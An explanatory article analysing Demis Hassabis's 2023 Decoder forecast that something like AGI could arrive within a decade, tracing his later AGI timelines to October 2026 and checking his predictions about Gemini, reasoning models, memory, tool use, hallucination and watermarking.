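# Demis Hassabis's 2023 forecast on Decoder that AGI could arrive within a decade

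## What Hassabis said about AGI on Decoder

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people can do, whereas most past AI systems could do only one task or a few. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said on Decoder, a podcast from the technology news site The Verge, that he would not be surprised if something like AGI came within ten years. He was talking to the podcast's host, Nilay Patel, who is also The Verge's editor-in-chief. The episode came out on 10 July 2023, so the ten years end in July 2033. Patel (2023) published a lightly edited transcript in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*.

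### Hassabis, DeepMind and the merger

Hassabis, a Londoner born in 1976, was a child chess prodigy who finished school two years early and co-created the video game Theme Park at 17, according to a Next Web article from when he took over the merged laboratory. He studied computer science and cognitive neuroscience, and in 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They specialized in combining deep learning, in which large artificial neural networks learn patterns from data, with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error towards a reward. They started with games, which supply plenty of data and a clear objective, and in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The company then turned to biology with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That work earned Hassabis a quarter of the 2024 Nobel Prize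 in Chemistry, according to *Demis Hassabis* (Nobel Prize Outreach, 2025).

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Hassabis told Patel that he and his co-founders sold because they could see how much more computing power the research would need, and Google had the most. Under the agreement, DeepMind continued to pursue general AI, and it later became a separate company from Google under their parent company, Alphabet. Google also had its own AI team, Google Brain, which started in 2011 and worked more closely with Google's products. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the neural network design behind large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language.

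In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on such a model, and Microsoft soon put the same technology into its search engine. On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced that DeepMind and Google Brain would become one unit under Hassabis. In the official account, *Google DeepMind* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), Pichai said that one team with Google's computers behind it would make faster progress. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told his staff much the same and added that the laboratory had to simplify how it made decisions. The reporters Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, called the merger Alphabet's latest move to keep from falling behind.

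Patel put it bluntly to Hassabis that ChatGPT appeared, everyone panicked and Google merged its laboratories. Hassabis accepted the order of events but called the connection "more indirect". He said several laboratories already had language models of roughly equal ability, and the public's appetite for them surprised every laboratory, including OpenAI. That appetite convinced Google's leaders that AI was ready to move from the laboratory into products. He was plainer in February 2026, when he told Fortune's editor-in-chief that even Google had lacked the computing power for two separate attempts to build one of the most capable models of the day (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

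Hassabis made his forecast less than three months into a new job, while he was defending a merger that he had presented to his staff as a faster way to reach AGI. His position gave him some reason to sound optimistic. He had already leaned towards an early date at a Wall Street Journal festival in May, as Bove (2023) reported.

### What he meant by AGI

Hassabis defined AGI early in the conversation, well before his forecast, when Patel asked why DeepMind had stayed outside Google. He described it as a system that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks "out of the box" and that "basically has all the cognitive capabilities that humans have".

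A system that outdoes every human at mathematics and programming would still fall short of this standard if it couldn't do something else that human minds can do. The standard covers only cognition, so a system could meet it without having a body or replacing any workers. Hassabis didn't specify which humans he meant. Matching a typical adult in everything is much easier than matching the best physicist, novelist and chess player at once, so anyone checking the forecast in 2033 will have to choose which comparison to use.

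He also did not offer a test for AGI. Later in the interview, when discussing benchmarks for AI systems in general, he said that researchers had plenty of suggestions but that these were still theoretical and philosophical, partly because nobody had properly defined many of the terms, even for the human brain. His own definition has the same problem, but he has kept to it. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026), a Chinese news report on an interview he gave in October 2026, reports that he defined AGI in practically the same words.

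### The exchange

Before asking Hassabis about AGI, Patel recalled that in Decoder's early days he had asked many car company chief executives when self-driving cars would arrive. They all said five years, and they had been saying that for five years. Hassabis agreed. Patel then asked him a similar question, how many years it would be until we have AGI, though he had the impression that this number had been shrinking.

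Before giving a forecast, Hassabis said there was a lot of uncertainty over how many big breakthroughs AGI still required, as opposed to simply scaling up existing methods. He said the date depended very much on this, because breakthroughs are harder and take longer. He then said that, as things stood, he "would not be surprised" if at some point in "the next decade" the field "approached something like AGI or AGI-like".

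Patel replied that he would come back in ten years to see if it had happened. "Sure," said Hassabis.

Podchaser's machine-made transcript of the audio has "approach" where The Verge's edit has "approached", but the two versions of the sentence otherwise agree in substance. In his reply, Patel took "the next decade" to mean ten years from that day rather than the 2030s, and Hassabis did not correct him.

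### A strict and a lenient reading

Almost every part of the sentence is weaker than it sounds in a headline. "Would not be surprised" gives no probability. It rules out that Hassabis put the chance at, say, one in a hundred, but it fits one in four about as well as nine in ten. "Approached" is weaker than "reached", "AGI-like" is weaker than "AGI", and "something like" weakens the claim further. Hassabis was therefore answering a slightly different question from Patel's, which was when we would *have* AGI.

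On a strict reading, the forecast is that AGI as Hassabis defined it will exist by July 2033. The forecast will be wrong if the best AI systems still lack even one ordinary human cognitive ability by then.

On the lenient reading, the forecast is true if AI has come close to AGI by July 2033, with systems that work at a human level across most cognitive tasks but still have some gaps. It would be false only if the field stalled well short of that. Hassabis supplied a rough test when he told Patel that the chatbots of 2023 were missing "things like planning and reasoning and memory". If the best systems in July 2033 are still badly deficient in these, or can manage them only in a few narrow fields, then nothing AGI-like has arrived.

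Many outcomes fall between the two. In those cases, Patel could come back and say that it had not happened, and Hassabis could answer that it more or less had. The wording favours Hassabis, although the question he was answering and his "Sure" favour Patel.

Strictly speaking, no outcome can refute the original sentence, because it describes what would surprise Hassabis. If someone says rain would not surprise them, a dry day does not prove them wrong. Testing whether a forecaster's sense of surprise is reliable would take many such statements, and this is only one. In July 2033, it will be possible to check whether AGI arrived within the decade, as he thought it might.

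Later in the interview, Patel brought up a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which Hassabis had signed. Hassabis explained that it concerned what systems might be able to do as they got closer to AGI. "We are nowhere near that now," he said, adding that the question did not apply to the technology of the next few years either. Together with his forecast, this suggests that he was thinking of the later part of the ten-year period.

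### Scaling, breakthroughs and the "brick wall"

When Patel pressed him on the route to AGI, Hassabis said that research is never a straight line, so nobody can predict its timelines with any certainty. He said one can look at trends, at how good the current ideas and projects are, and at how they are progressing. On that evidence, he thought the next five to ten years could go either way.

Hassabis said that existing methods might reach AGI through scaling alone. Scaling means making the same kind of model larger and giving it more computing power and data, and it had produced most of the recent gains in language models. He said that current techniques might also hit a "brick wall", where each further increase in scale would bring less improvement and laboratories would learn that they needed new ideas. "I wouldn't be surprised if that happened, either," he said.

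He had now used the same phrase of AGI within a decade and of a stall in the methods that were supposed to lead there. The two are compatible, as scaling could run out in, say, 2027 and a new idea could rescue the project by 2031. But they pull against each other, and one can see how by writing the forecast out:

P(AGI by 2033) = P(no wall) × P(AGI by 2033 if no wall) + P(wall) × P(AGI by 2033 if wall)

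Hassabis put no figures on any of this, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2033 if scaling keeps working and a 20% chance if it hits a wall. Someone who thinks a wall is 20% likely would then put the chance of AGI by 2033 at 68%, while someone who thinks a wall is 80% likely would put it at 32%. They disagree only about whether scaling will keep working, and both could honestly say that AGI within the decade would not surprise them. Hassabis claimed no knowledge on that question, saying, "Nobody knows which regime we're in." His forecast is therefore conditional, and summarizing it as "AGI within ten years" leaves out the condition.

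Hassabis said that whether AGI needs more breakthroughs was "an empirical question" and that he was "in a way" agnostic about it. He therefore thought it sensible to push as hard as possible on both scaling and exploratory research, and find out from the results. He said a large laboratory with a lot of resources could bet on both "maximally".

This is a reasonable way to cope with uncertainty, but "maximally" is hard to reconcile with what Hassabis said elsewhere. Earlier in the interview he told Patel that even a company of Google's size had to "pick our bets carefully", and he later said that Google merged its laboratories because it did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects. Chips being used to train a larger model cannot be used to test new ideas. The advice also suits Hassabis, since few other organisations could afford to follow it.

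Hassabis had some grounds for thinking that breakthroughs would come if AGI needed them. He said that while planning the merger, the two groups had each listed their top ten breakthroughs, and he reckoned that the combined list made up 80 to 90 percent of those behind the modern AI industry over the past decade. Taken literally, that means the whole field had 22 to 25 breakthroughs in ten years. At that rate, a handful more by 2033 would not be unusual. But the figure is very rough, because a top-ten list has ten entries even if the tenth is minor. The "big, big breakthroughs" that Hassabis thought AGI might require are also presumably rarer than the kind that fills out a list.

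Hassabis himself preferred new ideas. In an interview on the website of CBMM, a research centre at MIT, given before Google had a public chatbot, he said that his "research soul" had been a little disappointed by how inelegant the brute-force solution of more computing power and data was, but that it gave the best results, so Google would build on it too. By 2026 he no longer sounded agnostic. He told the podcast 20VC that AGI still required several major advances, including systems that keep learning after their training has ended, according to *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* (2026), published by The Decoder, a news site unconnected to Patel's podcast. He also told Stebbings, the host of 20VC, that "all the juice is being wrung out of" the last set of ideas, and that he expected laboratories able to invent new algorithms to pull ahead. These remarks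 come close to endorsing the scenario in his 2023 argument in which AGI takes longer.

### Why a better assistant would bring AGI closer

Hassabis was also optimistic because of the products Google now wanted from him. He expected chatbots to become universal personal assistants that people would use many times a day to choose books, plan and book trips, and get through their work. Such assistants would have to plan, remember and reason, and he considered the same abilities vital for AGI. He therefore saw the product and research roadmaps as helping each other.

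He gave tool use as an example. A language model asked to fold a protein or play chess can pass the request to a specialised program and return the answer in ordinary language. The user sees one system with many abilities, though several may be running underneath. Patel asked whether this led towards AGI or only to some maximum beyond which a different approach would be needed. Hassabis said it was "on the critical path to AGI".

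If he was right, the merger had not pulled DeepMind away from its original goal, and the money and attention that ChatGPT had drawn to chatbots would also speed up AGI. Products would also give researchers a check they could not get in the laboratory. He said later in the interview that when millions of people use a system every day, its makers find out whether their internal tests match reality.

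The argument supports the lenient reading better than the strict one. Planning, memory and reasoning may be necessary for AGI without being sufficient, and a company can sell an excellent assistant that lacks much of what human minds can do. Companies have a strong commercial incentive to improve the abilities that customers notice. It is less clear that they have an incentive to improve the rest, such as the ability to come up with a new scientific theory, which a system with *all* human cognitive capabilities would also need.

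## Hassabis's other AGI timelines, from 2010 to 2026

Hassabis has publicly given a rough date for AGI more than a dozen times. He usually gives a number of years from the present, such as "five to ten years", so comparing his statements requires counting forward from the date of each one. The resulting range is the statement's implied window, which for "five to ten years" in March 2025 is March 2030 to March 2035.

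### From "many decades" to "two to three years"

Hassabis shares the oldest estimate with DeepMind's other founders. He told Stebbings in April 2026 that when they started the company in 2010, his co-founder Shane Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would arrive. The founders extrapolated the growth of computing power and the progress of algorithms, he said, and "we predicted it would take around 20 years", which points to about 2030.

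Five years later, Hassabis gave a very different estimate in a public lecture at the British Museum, held on 4 November 2015 for the Royal Television Society and the Institution of Engineering and Technology. According to Bell (2015), in *Will smart machines out-create us?*, he told the audience that "human-level, general artificial intelligence is many decades away", but wanted the debate about it to start at once. "Many decades" is imprecise, but it can hardly mean fewer than three, which would put AGI in 2045 or later.

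At the Wall Street Journal's festival on 2 May 2023, Hassabis said AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" and that he saw no reason for progress to slow down (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). The Decoder interview followed in July. Early in 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel who hosts Decoder) mentioned that Legg favoured 2028 and asked Hassabis for his own date. Hassabis declined to give one but said he would not be surprised "if we had AGI-like systems within the next decade". The wording is almost the same as on Decoder, but "had" is stronger than "approached".

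In 2025 he gave three estimates in five months. In an interview published on 23 January, he said AGI was "probably three to five years away" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). At a DeepMind briefing on 17 March, he said five to ten years (SAN, *AI matching human intelligence ‘five to ten years away’*), and Burleigh (2025) reported the same range in *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years before*. In a video interview released on 3 June, he gave AGI a "maybe 50% chance" of arriving in the next five to ten years (WIRED, 2025, *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI*).

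At Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, reminded Hassabis that he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline" (World Economic Forum transcript). At a summit in India in February, he said "maybe in the next five to eight years" (Panda, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026; IANS, *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth*, 2026). In April he told Stebbings there was "a very good chance of it being within the next 5 years".

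In May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. In June he told an audience at Stanford's business school "Maybe 2030, plus or minus a year" (*Google DeepMind CEO Says We Don’t Have Much Time to Prepare*, 2026). In October he gave the Wall Street Journal his shortest estimate, two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻 and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

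| Date | Occasion | Estimate | Implied window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Founding of DeepMind, as he later retold it | About 20 years | Around 2030 |
| November 2015 | Royal Television Society lecture | Many decades | 2045 or later |
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal festival | A few years, maybe within a decade | By May 2033 |
| July 2023 | Decoder | Would not be surprised to approach something AGI-like in a decade | By July 2033 |
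| Early 2024 | Interview with Dwarkesh Patel | Would not be surprised by AGI-like systems in a decade | By early 2034 |
| January 2025 | Interview with Kantrowitz | Probably three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| March 2025 | DeepMind briefing | Five to ten years | March 2030 to March 2035 |
| June 2025 | Interview with WIRED | Maybe 50% in five to ten years | June 2030 to June 2035 |
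| January 2026 | Davos | Same kind of timeline as 50% by the end of the decade | Even odds by about the end of 2030 |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | Maybe five to eight years | February 2031 to February 2034 |
| April 2026 | Interview with Stebbings | Very good chance within five years | By April 2031 |
| May 2026 | Interview with Axios | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 to 2030 |
| June 2026 | Stanford business school | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
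| October 2026 | Interview with the Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

### How far the date has moved

Ten years from July 2023 ends in July 2033, and three years from October 2026 ends in October 2029. The outer edge of the window has therefore moved three years and nine months earlier. The number of years Hassabis quotes has fallen by more than that, from ten to three, because some of the ten years have simply passed:

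7 years = 3.25 years elapsed + 3.75 years of revision

If he had kept to the outer date he gave on Decoder, he would have said "within six and three-quarter years" in October 2026.

The comparison is rough because on Decoder he said only what would not surprise him, while in October he said what he expects. If in 2023 he gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2033, for example, then the date by which he thought it more likely than not was later than 2033, and his forecast has moved by more than three and three-quarter years. His use of the weaker term "AGI-like" on Decoder also suggests a larger shift.

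But his words in 2023 could also mean that he privately expected AGI around 2030 and gave ten years as a safe outer limit. In that case, his estimate has moved by only about a year, since the middle of the October window is April 2029.

His estimates also didn't change steadily between the two dates. The range he gave in January 2025 ended in January 2030, and the one he gave less than eight weeks later began in March 2030, so the two don't overlap. The latest date in the second range was more than five years later than in the first. He doesn't seem to have named any setback that would explain the change. More likely, the numbers are loose, and he picks a different round range depending on how the question comes up. In January, Kantrowitz had just asked whether AGI was a couple of years away, which may have prompted a shorter estimate.

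Hassabis's probabilities are also imprecise. He told WIRED there was a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, which, taken literally, leaves a 50% chance that it arrives after June 2035 or never. Beddoes remembered him giving the same 50% for the end of the decade, about five years sooner, and he accepted her version. A month later in India, he gave a range that started in 2031, after the decade's end, although Panda also wrote that he had suggested AGI could be a reality by then.

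Given swings of this size, a shift of three and three-quarter years between two interviews proves little. For the first two years after Decoder, the date moved back one month for every month that passed, the same pattern Nilay Patel had complained of in car company executives. Hassabis's outer limit was ten years in July 2023 and still ten years in June 2025, which moved the end of the window from July 2033 to June 2035. The India window ended in February 2034, still seven months later than Decoder's.

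Hassabis's estimates departed from the earlier pattern in the spring of 2026. All four ranges he gave from April to October end in 2031 or earlier, and four in a row are harder to attribute to imprecise wording. Between February and October, the latest date in his range moved four years and four months earlier, which is more than the net change since Decoder.

### Has his view changed since 2010?

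Stebbings asked Hassabis whether his view had changed and AGI now seemed closer. "Not really," he said, then recounted the 20-year prediction and added that they were "pretty much on track". The Decoder reported that his assessment had not changed since 2010. He had said much the same to Dwarkesh Patel in 2024, joking that 20-year projects usually stay 20 years away, and told WIRED in 2025 that the mission was "dead on track".

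He has a decent case. In a 2011 interview on the website LessWrong, cited in a 2023 TIME profile, Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. So at least one of DeepMind's founders was publicly naming a date close to 2030 when most AI researchers dismissed the idea. Of the twelve statements by Hassabis since 2023 in the table, ten have windows that include at least part of 2030, and the other two miss it by a few months. He made the 2015 remark to television people who were worried about their jobs, in a session where somebody also asked him about Stephen Hawking's fear of runaway AI, so he may have wanted to reassure them.

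That remark is the first evidence against him, though, because the 20-year plan had 15 years left to run in November 2015, and 15 years is not "many decades". He used the phrase again in his answer about Hawking, when discussing the science-fiction scenarios that people were getting carried away with, so it wasn't a slip of the tongue. According to Bell, he also told the same audience that better recommendation systems would arrive in "four or five years", so he was willing to name a short period when he had one in mind.

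The rest of the evidence for consistency is weaker than it looks. The written prediction is Legg's, and Hassabis's accounts of a shared 20-year estimate date from 2024 and later, when 2030 was already a fairly common forecast in his industry. A "20-year project" can also be a plan rather than a forecast. And "within a decade", said in 2023 or 2024, is such a wide range that its including 2030 is weak evidence of consistency.

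DeepMind's founding estimate seems to have been about 20 years, and Hassabis has repeated it often enough since 2024 that it probably means something to him. But his 2015 comments have two possible explanations, both awkward for him. Either he thought then that AGI was much further off and has since changed his view a great deal, or he privately expected it around 2030 and told the public something else. The second explanation would support his claim that he has been consistent, but it would make all his public timelines less informative, including the one on Decoder.

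In October 2026, six months after saying "Not really", he told the Wall Street Journal that he was moving his expected date closer and closer, according to 澎湃新闻. This is a small change from 2030, perhaps a year, but a much larger one from the "five to ten years" he gave in 2025.

### His reasons for a shorter estimate

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was still resisting a shorter timeline. He said that coding had improved remarkably, but that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a system can check whether its output is right. In the natural sciences, checking may require an experiment, which takes time. He also thought that coming up with a new hypothesis was harder than settling an existing one, and that AGI might need "one or two missing ingredients". AI systems that improve themselves without human help could speed up progress, but he wasn't sure that this would happen.

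By May he was more confident. He told Axios that the industry seemed to have found the right technical path and that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, were "really happening now". Coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement". The systems were not yet improving on their own, but the leading laboratories were all working on that. Faster engineers can build the next model sooner, which is a reason to shorten the estimate. It is harder to say by how much, because faster coding does little to shorten the physical experiments he had mentioned in January.

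He also gave a figure that had been missing on Decoder. In April he told Stebbings that there might be "a 50/50 chance" that AGI still needed breakthroughs on top of today's large models. Put next to his "very good chance" of AGI within five years, this tells us something about how he thinks. Suppose "very good" means 75%, and suppose that AGI is certain to arrive in time if no breakthrough is missing. Then, writing x for the chance that it arrives in time if one is missing:

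0.75 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x, so x = 0.5

Even on these generous assumptions, he must think researchers have at least a 50% chance of finding the missing ideas and building them into a working system within five years. That chance has to be higher still if AGI is less than certain even when no breakthrough is missing. His short timeline therefore depends heavily on confidence in future inventions, and in the same interview he said he would back Google to make them.

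The reasons reported in October are less persuasive. 澎湃新闻 linked the new estimate partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Hassabis also runs. In February 2026, Isomorphic reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how proteins bind to other molecules, and in May it raised $2.1 billion. But the funding reflects what investors expect, and a system that excels at one kind of chemistry is a long way from having all the cognitive capabilities of a human.

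### Legg, Hinton and Bengio

Legg's forecast has been steadier than Hassabis's. He told TIME that he first arrived at 2028 more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and that he had not changed his mind. Hassabis's October window starts in the last months of 2028, so the two founders now nearly agree. Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been among those who dismissed Legg's date, but TIME reported that in 2023 they changed their minds and predicted human-level AI within five to 20 years. Their range, 2028 to 2043, starts at Legg's date and ends ten years after the Decoder forecast does.

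### How much an executive's forecasts can tell us

Hassabis sees models before their release and knows what his researchers plan to try next, so a change in his estimate could reflect evidence that outside forecasters lack. But outsiders can't inspect that evidence, and he has several reasons to talk about AGI as if it were close. A near date helps a laboratory attract researchers and justify its spending on computers, and it helps him get governments to listen. He told Axios that he had deliberately chosen some terms that were "a little bit provocative", such as "foothills of the singularity", to create urgency. He was talking about his terms and not his dates, although the public hears both together.

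Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because Hassabis's rivals have the same interest and have usually named earlier dates. In *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, Perrigo (2025) called his forecast of five to ten years "rather pessimistic" by the industry's standards. At the time, Sam Altman of OpenAI was predicting AGI before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it could come as early as 2026. Perrigo attributed part of the difference to definitions, since OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, while Hassabis also expects it to produce new scientific explanations.

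Hassabis's statements are a good record of what he was prepared to say in public, and they show that he stopped pushing the date back in 2026. They are much weaker evidence about AGI itself. The fourteen entries in the table are one man's opinion at different times, so they can't corroborate each other. The direction of the recent changes also proves less than it might seem to. A forecaster who expects to move a date closer next year should move it now, so repeated moves in one direction mean that progress keeps surprising him or that he holds some of his opinion back. His latest estimate is easier to check than the Decoder forecast because it names a shorter period and makes a firmer claim. Its three years run out in October 2029, nearly four years before Nilay Patel is due back.

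## What became of Gemini and the abilities he called missing

Hassabis also made several smaller predictions on Decoder about Google's next models and what AI systems would soon be able to do. Enough time has passed to judge most of them, and they are easier to check than his forecast of AGI.

### Gemini's three years

Gemini was unreleased when the interview came out. Hassabis described it to Patel as a family of "next-generation multimodal large models", which work with images and sound as well as text, and said it combined the best ideas of the two merged laboratories. Google released the first version that December. Its technical leads were Jeff Dean, who had run Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind, so the description was accurate. Hassabis was in charge of the project, however, so his accuracy here is little evidence of forecasting skill.

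Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google spent two years catching up with its rivals, and that in late 2025 Gemini 3 beat every competitor and led OpenAI to declare an internal "code red". Then Google fell behind again. In May 2026 it promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but the model still wasn't out in August. By then, Google's best released model ranked below those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* put the gap in coding at roughly six months. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the trouble had started in the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with OpenAI on chat.

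Gemini 4 followed in October, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results under the headline *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. The same month, Alphabet said the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (PPC Land, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*). Hassabis had predicted assistants that people would use several times a day, but a monthly count can't confirm that because it includes anyone who opened the app once.

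### "I would bet on us"

Hassabis was confident that Google would make the next key breakthroughs too. "I would bet on us," he told Patel, citing the two laboratories' record and what he thought was the world's biggest collection of great researchers. He expected the merged laboratory to work even faster.

That collection has since lost some of its best-known members. In a single week of June 2026, Gemini's co-lead Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. On 5 August, news broke that Dean and Vinyals were leaving to start a company, with Google as an investor. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the same day to become Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took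 over its daily operations and reports to Pichai.

In his memo to staff, Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google did not attribute the change to its late models, but outsiders connected the two. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote that Google needed to catch up in coding while Hassabis cared more about other research, such as world models, which simulate how an environment behaves. The host of Decoder's episode on the shake-up, *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, said that Hassabis had "ascended into Google heaven".

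So far the bet looks doubtful. The most important advance in language models since the interview is probably the reasoning model, and OpenAI was first to release one. Google's rivals also pulled ahead in coding agents. But Hassabis was talking about a decade, and Gemini 4 shows how fast the ranking can change. Kavukcuoglu isn't responsible for all of that recovery, since Google said it was training Gemini 4 before he took over.

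### Planning, reasoning and memory

Hassabis's best prediction, made almost in passing, was that planning, deep reinforcement learning, problem-solving and reasoning would come back "in the next wave" after the chatbots of 2023. Later in the interview, he used game programs to sketch how this might work. He told Patel that a chess or Go program searches ahead before it moves and sometimes switches from its first choice to a better one. He could imagine "some kind of process like that with words and language".

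Fourteen months later OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and it can go back if a step turns out badly. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding the attempts that end in a correct answer. Agents extend this process to actions, such as running code or opening a web page, and use each result to choose the next step.

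*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name, made up of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. At its launch in March, humans could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was beating the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels, according to a statement by the foundation's Greg Kamradt that OpenAI published. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Nearly 30 points therefore depended on the software around the model.

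Paid work is a harder test of planning because a project can go wrong at any stage. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), though it still fell short on most projects.

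Hassabis has kept revising his list of what is missing:

| Date | Occasion | Abilities he called missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Decoder | Planning, reasoning, memory |
| January 2025 | Interview with Kantrowitz | Reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, inventing hypotheses, consistency |
| January 2026 | Interview on CMSWire | Continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows |
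| February 2026 | Talk at the Indian Institute of Science | True creativity, continual learning, long-term planning, consistency |
| April 2026 | Interview with Y Combinator | Continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory |

Hassabis has narrowed the older items on his list, from "planning" to "long-term planning" and from "reasoning" to "long-term reasoning". In February he said that systems could plan over the short term but not over a longer one, Mathrubhumi reported. The main addition is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, which he still called "unsolved" in April in the Y Combinator interview *Demis Hassabis*.

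Today's language models mostly can't keep learning after training, because the numbers that training sets inside them stay the same while people use them. A model can look up a fact on the web and use it in an answer without learning it. When an interviewer raised this problem in January, Hassabis said AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", including continual learning, according to CMSWire.

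In *FIRESIDE CHAT*, the Indian Institute of Science's transcript of the February event, Hassabis explains why giving a model more text to work with doesn't solve the problem. A model's context window, the material it can consider at one time, is a kind of working memory. Gemini's holds about a million tokens, or small pieces of data, which is enough for some 20 minutes of video. But the model keeps everything, whether it matters or not, and searching through it all takes a lot of computation. People remember mainly what is important, and Hassabis suggests that AI may be missing the ability to forget.

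Hassabis was right about reasoning and largely right about planning. Memory has improved, but he says this is partly due to brute force.

### One model, many tools

Hassabis also expected chatbots to pass specialised requests to other programs, and models now do this routinely. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra booked a tennis court, laid out a circuit board in design software and drafted a tax return.

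But these tools are mostly programs made for people, and the general model does the reasoning itself, whereas Hassabis had imagined it passing the hard part to another AI. By February 2026 he was telling an audience at IISc that building one general system was probably more efficient than building hundreds of specialised ones, because general abilities carry over to specialised fields. He was right about tool use but underestimated how much the central model would learn to do alone. That error suggests faster progress towards AGI, since a system that needs a separate specialist for every task isn't very general.

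### Accuracy

In 2023 chatbots often made things up. Hassabis told Patel that when he asked them for the key papers in a field, they would invent plausible titles and attribute them to famous researchers. But he saw no theoretical reason why the systems couldn't become extremely accurate and reliable "in the next few years".

More than three years later, the answer depends on the model. Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions and calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

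hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer)

In November 2026 the firm reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% at maximum effort. In late October it had measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. If two models each get 60 questions out of 100 right, the one with a rate of 59% would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline 16, while the one with a rate of 4% would answer about two wrongly and decline 38. The rate therefore measures whether a model declines when it cannot answer correctly, and a model that declined every question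 would get a perfect score of zero.

Argon's result supports Hassabis's claim that nothing in principle prevents reliable systems. It doesn't show that the industry has achieved them, since some of the most capable models still guess at least half the time when they lack the answer. Hassabis had anticipated one reason for this when he told Patel that DeepMind's experimental chatbot Sparrow could be made perhaps ten times better at sticking to facts and rules, but would sometimes become less fluent and creative as a result. Users may well prefer a model that answers confidently to one that often says "I don't know".

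### Watermarks and human raters

Hassabis wanted to build a hidden watermark into the process that creates AI-generated material, so that people and future AI systems could recognise it. He said Google hoped to release one that couldn't easily be removed and perhaps offer it to other companies. Google launched SynthID for images seven weeks after the interview, later extended it to audio, video and text, and in 2024 released the text version for anyone to use. The "solution" he saw on the horizon has been only partial, because thorough rewriting or translation can erase the signal in text, and watermarking can't identify material from a model whose maker doesn't use it.

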